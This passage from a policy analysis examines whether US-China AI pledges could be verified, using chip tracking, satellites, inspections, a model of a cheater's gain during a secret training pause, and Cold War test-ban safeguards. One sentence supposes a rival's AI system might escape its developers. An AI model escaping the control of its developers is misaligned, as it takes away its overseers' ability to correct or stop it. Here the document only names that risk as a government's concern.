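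The White House accord of September 2026 will not let outsiders see much more. Its auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. Nobody could show that they had broken such a promise.

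Still, the public found out about both hacks within months. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into a foreign website, outsiders would probably have heard only if the victim spoke up. The Chinese government might have known sooner than Washington would, because since November 2025 its rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The authorities then decide what to tell the public.

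### How checking could work

Suppose the two countries promised to declare every training run above a certain size, an example from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each side used its declared computers as it said and that it has no undeclared ones.

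| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | New chips that never arrive at a declared site | Older chips, and factories that inspectors cannot enter | Partly, as company sales records |
| Satellites | Sites using about 10 megawatts or more | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Power records | Heavy, constant use of electricity | Whether AI is the cause | Yes, if the utility cooperates |
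| Data centre inspections | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Sites nobody declared | The basic techniques do, but no agreement allows it |
| Records of training runs | False claims about what declared chips did | Runs on undeclared chips | Not in a form that would stop a determined state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size, if someone talks | Small, loyal teams | Yes |

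Inspectors would start counting chips at the factory, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could then follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would be enough to control the new supply. But China also makes AI chips in its own factories, and the United States could not count those from TSMC's records.

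Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the companies. But it located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

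The best sign of an AI data centre in satellite images is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant looks far too big for the building. The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One researcher trained a program to spot data centres in satellite images, and it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones.

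Power records can support a suspicion but rarely settle it, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

Whether 10 megawatts is a good enough limit depends on what the agreement bans. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table below shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to break the strictest and loosest of these limits, assuming each H100 runs at 40 percent of its top speed.

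| Hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | About 10 months | About 800 years |
| 10,000 chips | About 3 days | About 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | A few hours | About 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in detecting violations of the loosest limit, but a country could break the strictest one with hardware that fits in a shipping container. Any limit would also have to fall as training became more efficient, so smaller hidden sites would start to matter. Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

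At a declared site, inspectors could match each chip's serial number to a list and look for signs of tampering. To detect undeclared chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a simple comparison between the electricity a site uses and what its declared chips should need. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors check chip use continuously, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites.

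Governments might not use inspection rights even when they have them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

**Records of training runs.** Counting chips doesn't show what they were doing. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to find out:

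- Security features inside the chips could keep a log of their work.
- Devices attached to the network could copy the data passing between chips, to compare with what the operator declared.
- Inspectors could repeat part of a declared run on computers both sides trust and see whether the results match. Power meters would help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

They think engineers could eventually make all three work. For now, they expect a determined state could get around them, and some versions would need new chips or other new hardware.

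Even perfect records of large runs would miss much of the research that makes models better. Scher, who works at an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites an analysis of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

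A secret project big enough to matter needs skilled staff, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Spies can watch a group of that size, and inspectors can interview its members. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family.

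These methods would reveal more about the United States than about China, because Chinese engineers face harsher punishment for talking. They can also be slow, as the long wait for a defector from the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will have fewer people who could expose it.

### Why a country with nothing to hide might refuse inspectors

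Governments could in principle solve much of this by letting inspectors go everywhere, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an inspection thorough enough to prove a country is keeping an agreement may also reveal enough to help a rival defeat that country.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost *k* to try to build a weapon, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watcher notices the attempt with probability *τ*. The model assumes that success becomes obvious at once, so the total chance of exposure is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Let *S* be the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance, and *G* what the cheat gains from success. Ignoring a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold only if

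(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10 percent. If the weapon is worth 50, the watcher must notice at least a third of the failed attempts. If it is worth 80, the watcher must notice at least two thirds. The more decisive people believe a lead in AI would be, the more closely the watcher has to look. Cheating on AI is also harder to police than the model suggests, because a state could finish a powerful AI system and keep it secret. If success stays hidden unless the watcher notices it, the required shares rise to 40 and 70 percent.

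The second condition protects the state being watched. Inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather break the agreement, either by attacking or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned. If proving compliance takes more openness than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would honour one.

Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him, so inspections could have endangered him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, if Beijing refused to let Americans into its data centres,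 the refusal alone would be weak evidence of cheating.

The theory also explains which agreements succeeded. The naval powers of the 1920s could limit battleships because spies and newspapers could see them under construction. They made no deal on military aircraft, because factories that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and the inspections needed to tell the difference would have exposed Britain's weak defences. A large AI data centre is as hard to hide as a shipyard, but outsiders would struggle to judge its purpose, as they did with aircraft factories.

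Daley lists what an inspector might learn while checking the size of one training run. The number of chips, their connections and how busy they are could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites work for the military and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Better instruments do not necessarily help, because technology for checking an agreement can also be used to gain a military advantage, a general point made in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Daley adds that a rival could store harmless-looking records and use better AI years later to learn more from them.

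Coe and Vaynman expect closed countries to resist inspection more, because they have more secrets to lose. That fits China, which Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes as hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control needs. But the United States would have serious objections too. Washington already accuses Chinese firms of copying American models from the outside, so it would hardly welcome Chinese inspectors near the computers that hold them. In the early 1980s it proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

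The two sides eventually found a way around that problem. For the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Americans proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. An equivalent for AI would report only that no run had crossed the limit. Daley writes that it "remains conjecture" whether anyone can build one that works against a hostile state. A neutral inspection agency might also help, if each country believed the other had not infiltrated it.

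### Is Sacks right that nobody can verify?

Sacks is right for now that Americans "can't verify" the joint slowdown he opposed. No inspectors have access, the methods for checking training runs are not secure, and much of the relevant research is too small in scale to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten do not try to work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The claim goes too far if applied to AI in general. Satellites can already find most large data centres that nobody has tried to hide, and anyone can test China's open-weight models. Sacks was more optimistic in 2025, while echoing Nvidia's objections to limits on chip exports. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so it is "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be." The two statements are compatible, since checking that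 known racks haven't moved is much easier than finding secret ones. But checking known racks would support at least a count of declared chips.

He also made the Cold War sound easier than it was. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, so that year's treaty left out underground tests. Daley argues that scientists could tell the two governments how likely they were to miss a test, but science could not settle how much risk to accept. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification of AI is impossible. He proposes a lower standard, under which the chance of being caught and the consequences are great enough that keeping the agreement makes more sense than cheating.

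Sacks's claim fits the military pledges that Washington has already accepted better than it fits a limit on large data centres. Counting chips would not reveal whether a human controls the decision to use nuclear weapons. To prove human control, a government would have to show its rival how its launch system works, and no nuclear power is likely to do so.

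## How much would the honest side lose if the other secretly broke an AI pledge?

The loss depends mostly on what the pledge makes the honest side give up. If both countries promise to stop training better models, the honest side loses ground every month the other cheats undetected. If they promise only to test models before release, the honest side loses little more than the time and money the tests take.

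### A pause that one side breaks in secret

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more capable models, and one of them carries on in secret. A simple formula gives the rough size of its gain:

*L* = *s* × (*D* + *R*)

Here *L* is the cheat's gain, in months of normal progress, and *s* is the share of its normal pace it can maintain in secret. *D* is the detection time and *R* is the response time, both in months.

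Suppose the cheat works at half speed (*s* = 0.5), the honest side takes a year to find out (*D* = 12), and the honest side then needs three months to restart its own programme (*R* = 3). The cheat gains 0.5 × (12 + 3), or 7.5 months of progress. These inputs are illustrative, because no two countries have ever tried such a pause.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it rises about 9 points in 7.5 months. An earlier estimate of 15 points a year gives almost the same result. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly 8 points apart, according to Epoch AI.

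Another yardstick is the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in mid-2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, 7.5 months of progress would let the cheat's models handle tasks about 3.7 times as long as before (2 to the power of 7.5 ÷ 4). If the honest side's models could manage a two-hour task, the cheat's could manage one of more than seven hours.

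The result is sensitive to every input:

| Change to the example | Gain in months | Index points | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 9 | 3.7 times |
| The cheat keeps up only 20 percent of its pace | 3 | 3.5 | 1.7 times |
| The cheat keeps up 80 percent | 12 | 14 | 8 times |
| Detection takes 3 months | 3 | 3.5 | 1.7 times |
| Detection takes 4 years | 25.5 | 30 | 83 times |
| The response takes 12 months | 12 | 14 | 8 times |

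The United States did not have strong grounds to suspect the Soviet biological weapons programme until four years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. An estimate of the honest side's loss that extrapolates a trend over that long would not be very reliable.

The formula is crude in other ways too. Once caught, the cheat has no reason to hide and might run at full speed while the other side restarts, which would raise its gain to 9 months. But the honest side would probably restart in stages and begin to recover before the three months ended.

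### Compared with what?

The gain in the example is close to the existing gap between the two countries. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article adds that the gap could grow to nine months.

Other measures give different results. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, Bloomberg Intelligence reported in early October that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. But a small difference in scores can mean a long delay if the last few points are the hardest to gain.

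Even estimates in months depend on the method. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the nearest American one above it, with the nearest one below it, or with a smooth trend. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers smooth trends. Because the methods differ, a figure such as "six to seven months" is good for little more than a rough comparison.

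Suppose China starts 6.5 months behind and both countries normally advance at the same pace. The table uses the same illustrative inputs to show where they would stand 15 months later.

| | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 15 months | 15 months | 6.5 months |
| Both sides pause | 0 | 0 | 6.5 months |
| China cheats | 0 | 7.5 months | 1 month behind |
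| The United States cheats | 7.5 months | 0 | 14 months |

A cheating China would slightly overtake the United States, while a cheating United States would more than double its lead. Neither outcome is far outside recent experience. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap has varied by as much as ten months without anyone breaking a pledge. But the same gap could matter more in future if the models are far more capable.

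The first row is the right baseline for a government deciding whether to sign. With no pledge, the rival advances by 15 months in the open instead of 7.5 months in secret. If Washington mainly fears what a Chinese system might do, such as escape its developers or help terrorists make a weapon, even a cheated pause leaves it facing a weaker system than no pause would. Washington's own defensive tools would also have stopped improving during the pause, however, which somewhat weakens this argument. If Washington mainly fears losing its lead, the cheated pause leaves it 7.5 months worse off.

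Leaving out an option can determine the result of this sort of comparison. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and it favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither would build. Critics of AI pledges make the opposite omission when they compare a broken pledge only with a kept one and leave out the case where there is no pledge.

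### Chips, copying and self-improving AI

A shortage of chips would lower *s*. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has had less access to advanced chips since Washington tightened its rules on renting them abroad. If a company working in the open can't get enough chips, a secret project would presumably struggle more. An American cheat would have less trouble finding chips, but it would have to divert them from paying customers without anyone noticing. But *s* wouldn't fall to zero in either country, because much useful research needs only a handful of chips.

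A Chinese programme that keeps pace today might also slow down once it was running alone. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies have advanced partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. If the Americans really paused, there would soon be no better American model left to copy. This is speculative, but if it is right, a figure for *s* based on China's recent progress would be too high.

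AI that speeds up AI research pushes the other way. The basic formula assumes a steady pace, but a cheat whose models do more and more of the research would accelerate. If its pace doubles every *T* months, the gain becomes

*L* = *s* × (*T* ÷ ln 2) × (2^((*D* + *R*) ÷ *T*) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With a pace that doubles every year and the other inputs unchanged, the gain rises from 7.5 months to about 12. The bigger change comes with longer detection. If discovery takes two years instead of one, the steady formula gives 13.5 months, while this one gives more than 32. An extra year of secrecy is then worth much more than the first year was.

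The main disagreement about the size of the loss is over how far the cheating side's lead could grow. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI doing its own research could produce a runaway lead. They were answering *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence is largely that AI companies expect a runaway lead. They quote Dario Amodei's claim that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This evidence shows what the companies are aiming for, but not that they will succeed.

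The acceleration also complicates a proposal by Wagman. The two countries would agree on early warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and slow down or pause particular kinds of work when the signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Neither side would have to pause in ordinary times. But the pause would begin just as research was speeding up, when a few months of cheating would help the cheater most.

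The honest side would lose less if it could use published or stolen models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Lawfare, a national security website, has published the general argument that a temporary lead in AI should bring little reward, because weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them and digital technology is easier to copy. This is persuasive for ordinary competition, in which companies sell or publish what they make, but a government that had broken a pause would keep its model to itself. The honest side could not download or distil the model and would have to steal it. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", so theft may well be possible. The honest side would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and it would not get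 the team that knows how to build the next one.

### A pledge to test models before release

Now suppose the two countries promise only to test each advanced model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and one of them secretly skips the tests. The honest side's researchers keep working on the next model while the testers examine the last one, so the delay does not add up from model to model. If *d* is the delay before each release and *c* the share of research effort that testing uses up, the loss is roughly

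*L* = *d* + *c* × (*D* + *R*)

With a delay of one month and 2 percent of the effort (again made-up figures), the same 15 months of deception would set the honest side back 1.3 months, or about 1.5 index points. Even if the cheating stayed hidden for 14½ years, which is how long the Soviet germ programme went before a defector described it in detail, the loss would be only about 4.5 months.

The honest side also benefits from keeping the pledge, because it learns about dangerous flaws in its own models whatever the other side does. It could lose more if the pledge requires companies to hold back any model that fails testing. A developer that keeps a model off the market for six months could lose a good deal of business, and if it can't use the model internally either, the pledge starts to resemble a pause.

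On these figures, the legal form of a pledge matters less than R Street suggests when it accepts voluntary norms but opposes enforceable limits. An honest country would lose about a month under a binding treaty that required tests, but could lose more than seven months under an informal agreement to stop training.

The military pledges do not fit the formula, because the honest side gives up speed in a fight. Under the Shenzhen pledge, a military that waits for human approval might react minutes later than one that does not, and in a war it could lose ships or aircraft as a result. It might need only new orders to respond to the cheating if it had already built and tested a faster system, but it might need years if it had treated the pledge as a reason not to build one.

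The honest side's loss is harder to see for the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons. If China secretly let a machine decide when to launch, American submarines could still retaliate. The worst result would be a launch by mistake, but that danger would be just as great without the pledge.

### When a country can afford to be cheated

According to Jervis, whether rivals can cooperate depends largely on whether each could survive being cheated. He uses the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A well-fed hunter can risk a companion running off after a rabbit, but a starving one will probably chase the rabbit himself, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

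States differ in the same way. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would already have been in grave danger by the time a threat was clear. Austria therefore insisted on a right to interfere in other countries' affairs, while Britain saw no need for one. Jervis concludes that states able to "afford to be cheated" can trust others more easily and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of trouble.

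Americans had this argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if Moscow got the bomb first. President Harry Truman went ahead with the programme, so nobody found out whether the opponents were right. The dispute over AI is about the same question, and there is no more evidence now than there was then.

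Jervis thought the best situation was one in which a country loses little if the other side cheats, but both lose a lot if cooperation collapses. A pledge to test models nearly meets the first condition, but a long pause does not unless leads in AI turn out to be easy to close.

He also recommended breaking large bargains into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. For example, the two countries could agree to pause for three months at a time and renew only after a check. If every check worked, the cheating side in the original example would gain 0.5 × (3 + 3), or 3 months, instead of 7.5. If the checks missed the hidden site, the shorter terms would make no difference.

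A big lead does not fully solve the problem. Jervis notes that a state which is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can also exploit them, which makes them more suspicious. An American government that felt secure enough to sign a pause might look to Beijing like one that could break it without much risk. Jervis says a state can encourage cooperation by making its rival *less* vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts even thought both countries would benefit if the Soviets protected their missiles better. The AI equivalent might be to relax some limits on chips, which few people in Washington would welcome.

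Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have revived the idea of making a rival's lead survivable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to withstand an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever develops the most advanced systems first. Another RAND study argues that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption it causes, though the study limits this claim to "plausible intermediate scenarios". Resilience would be less useful against a rival with an overwhelming lead, the case that most worries the critics.

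### What happens after the discovery?

The three-month response in the example assumes that the honest side acts promptly once it knows about the cheating. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this was the weakest part of arms control. In "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961, he wrote that inspectors will not deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé (1960) had already considered, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, whether the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

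*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé separated measures that restore the military balance from measures that punish. If the worst that can happen is restoration, the cheat's bet is, in Iklé's summary, "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does.

In an AI pause, the odds would favour the cheat even more. Once the honest side resumed training, the cheat's lead would stop growing but would not shrink. Even if the honest side then advanced 25 percent faster than the cheat, which is optimistic, it would need 30 months to make up a 7.5-month loss.

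Punishment would deter better, but the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a fiercer arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". He expected governments to hesitate because they might not want to endanger policies that seemed more promising than countering a past breach. President George H. W. Bush's silence at Malta about the Soviet germ programme fits this description. A president might also stay silent about a hidden data centre to protect a trade truce.

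Proving the case to others also takes time. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, which came to doubt American evidence in general. He adds that countries that a breach does not endanger may not help punish it.

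Washington would need Dutch help to punish a Chinese breach by tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, since the most advanced machines come from the Netherlands. Each month spent persuading the Dutch would add to *R*. Beijing could respond faster to an American breach by withholding rare earths, which it can do without another country's agreement.

### Threatening sabotage

The honest side could also try to sabotage the cheater's programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference and hacking to physical attacks as a last resort.

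The formula subtracts any delay caused by sabotage from the cheater's gain, so an attack that set the cheater back six months would cut its gain in the pause example from 7.5 months to 1.5. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for such attacks: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It argues that the standoff can be stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and is able to damage them.

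Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the two sides can see each other's AI progress well enough. He warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. He also worries about false alarms.

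When one side secretly breaks a pledge, missing its project altogether is the more serious error. Nobody can sabotage a site they haven't found, so the threat of sabotage can shorten the response time but not the detection time. It may even delay detection by giving the cheating side another reason to hide.

Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it might as well take its chances. This is the same reasoning as in Iklé's coin toss. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, leaving less for research, and that doing so would reveal its intentions and make harsher measures easier to justify.

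*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

There may also be too little time to intervene. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, notes that proposals to stop dangerous projects by force assume a stage when outsiders can both notice the work and interrupt it. Another critic, David Abecassis, says that self-improving AI might pass through that stage in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years. Even if they are right, taking 12 months to detect the project could use up most of that time.

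In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja think restraint must be backed by a threat, because wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. But if Washington claimed a right to sabotage Chinese projects that broke a pledge, it could hardly deny Beijing the same right. American data centres are easier to find than Chinese ones, and Beijing might act on suspicion alone.

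## What have states done to stay alert after signing?

A country can prepare for its rival to break an agreement without threatening anybody. Within the agreement's terms, it can keep its scientists employed, monitor its rival and stay ready to restart the banned work. Such measures are *hedging safeguards*, which a country can take without its rival's consent or proof of cheating. American presidents have promised them for every nuclear testing treaty on which the Senate has voted.

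### The four conditions of 1963

The Joint Chiefs did not expect Moscow to honour the Limited Test Ban Treaty out of goodwill. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (1963), they assumed that the Soviet Union would test in secret whenever it safely could. They therefore asked how much successful cheating would matter, and judged it "a relatively minor factor" in the military balance if the United States took four precautions:

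1. "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, which the treaty allowed.
2. Modern weapons laboratories that would attract and keep good scientists.
3. The facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly.
4. Better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

They worried less about cheating than about euphoria at home, but the third condition also reflected the recent shock of renewed Soviet nuclear testing. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing under an informal moratorium, a pledge rather than a treaty. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that Moscow resumed testing on 1 September 1961. President Kennedy began underground tests within weeks but waited until the following spring to begin atmospheric ones.

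Letters printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) give the Pentagon's deadlines for meeting the third condition. Once a president decided to resume testing, the United States should be able to test existing weapons within about two months, new designs within about three, and the effects of an explosion on other equipment within about six.

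The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American warheads, raised its 1964 estimate for readiness from $6 million to $73.2 million and its estimate for underground testing from $88 million to $130.6 million. It also asked for twelve building projects, including a $255,000 cafeteria extension at the Livermore laboratory, which it said would help attract and keep scientists. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman, guessed that the safeguards would cost about $1 billion in capital and $250 million a year to run. He complained that he had not heard of anyone in charge of the whole effort.

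Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter of 10 September, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 study, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, credits the letter with winning the support of the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and through him the Senate's.

### How the promises aged

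The underground testing programme lasted longest. The United States carried out more than 700 underground tests after the treaty, though the pace slowed. American tests of all kinds averaged 43 a year in the 1960s, 23 in the 1970s and 17 in the 1980s.

Readiness to test in the atmosphere faded much sooner. In October 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department cut the programme's budget and accepted a longer response time. They stopped joint exercises, halved contractor support and let the stock of sampling rockets lapse. In January 1976 President Gerald Ford lowered the standard from the ability to resume testing "promptly" to a "basic capability" to resume.

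The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) describes regular reports in which the Chiefs graded the safeguards. In July 1977 they found support for underground testing and for the laboratories only "marginally adequate". In October 1979 they gave that grade to underground testing alone. Both times they rated readiness to resume banned tests as adequate, but this is less reassuring because Ford had just made the standard easier to meet. Censors have removed the grades for monitoring, but the Chiefs expected planned improvements to meet the monitoring requirement only in the early 1980s, nearly twenty years after the treaty. The 1979 report reached the defence secretary a year after the period it covered, too late to give early warning of any problems.

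Congress itself ended two of the original promises. In 1990 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to approve two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, and attached a safeguard calling for "effective and continuing" underground tests. But in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on testing, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test since September of that year. In 1993 Congress also banned spending on readiness for atmospheric tests.

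Some of this was justified. The laboratories had learned more from underground tests than anyone expected, so atmospheric tests mattered less, and keeping a Pacific island base ready for them was expensive. A government can reasonably drop a safeguard once the danger has passed. But nobody in 1963 had set out what would have to change first, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was saving money sensibly or had lost interest.

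### Six safeguards and a lost vote

President Bill Clinton announced six safeguards for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in August 1995, a year before he signed it. According to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*, the Joint Chiefs had devised the original safeguards in 1963 to win over sceptics, and Clinton needed to do the same. The table compares the 1963 safeguards with those in the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997).

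| Aim | 1963 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons reliable | Underground tests | Scientific experiments without nuclear tests |
| Keep skilled people | Modern laboratories | The same |
| Be able to resume | Atmospheric tests "promptly" | A "basic capability" to resume testing |
| Watch the rival | One promise covering monitoring and intelligence | Two separate promises |
| Leave if necessary | 90 days' notice, under the treaty itself | The president prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer vouch for a vital weapon |

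The new safeguards persuaded the Joint Chiefs to support the treaty, but not the Senate. In 1999 senators adopted the safeguards without objection as conditions of approval, then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said he had no problems with the safeguards. The 1963 treaty had let the laboratories keep testing underground, and its safeguards protected that testing. The 1995 safeguards offered a substitute for testing, but opponents did not believe one existed.

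The government ran much of the programme anyway. Congress gave $68.9 billion to maintaining warheads in the budgets from 1996 to 2008. The Congressional Research Service explains that supporters of the treaty cite that money and thirteen annual assurances that the weapons were sound. Opponents cite Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who complained in office of a "serious brain drain" among weapons designers. They could also point to equipment problems in a network of earthquake sensors that helps detect nuclear tests. One of its two main instruments had been out of production for ten years, and failures of the other had tripled.

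Both sides could be right because the safeguards had no targets for measuring progress. Such targets are hard to set, because a budget figure shows what a government spent but not what it got, and a fixed goal may become pointless when the technology changes. The reaction times of 1963 were a better kind of target, since anyone with access could tell whether the Pentagon could meet them.

Joe Biden, then a senator, also pointed out in 1999 that Clinton's safeguards were only statements of policy and could not bind later presidents. Conditions in the Senate's resolution would have bound them, but those conditions never took effect because the treaty failed.

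### The price of New START

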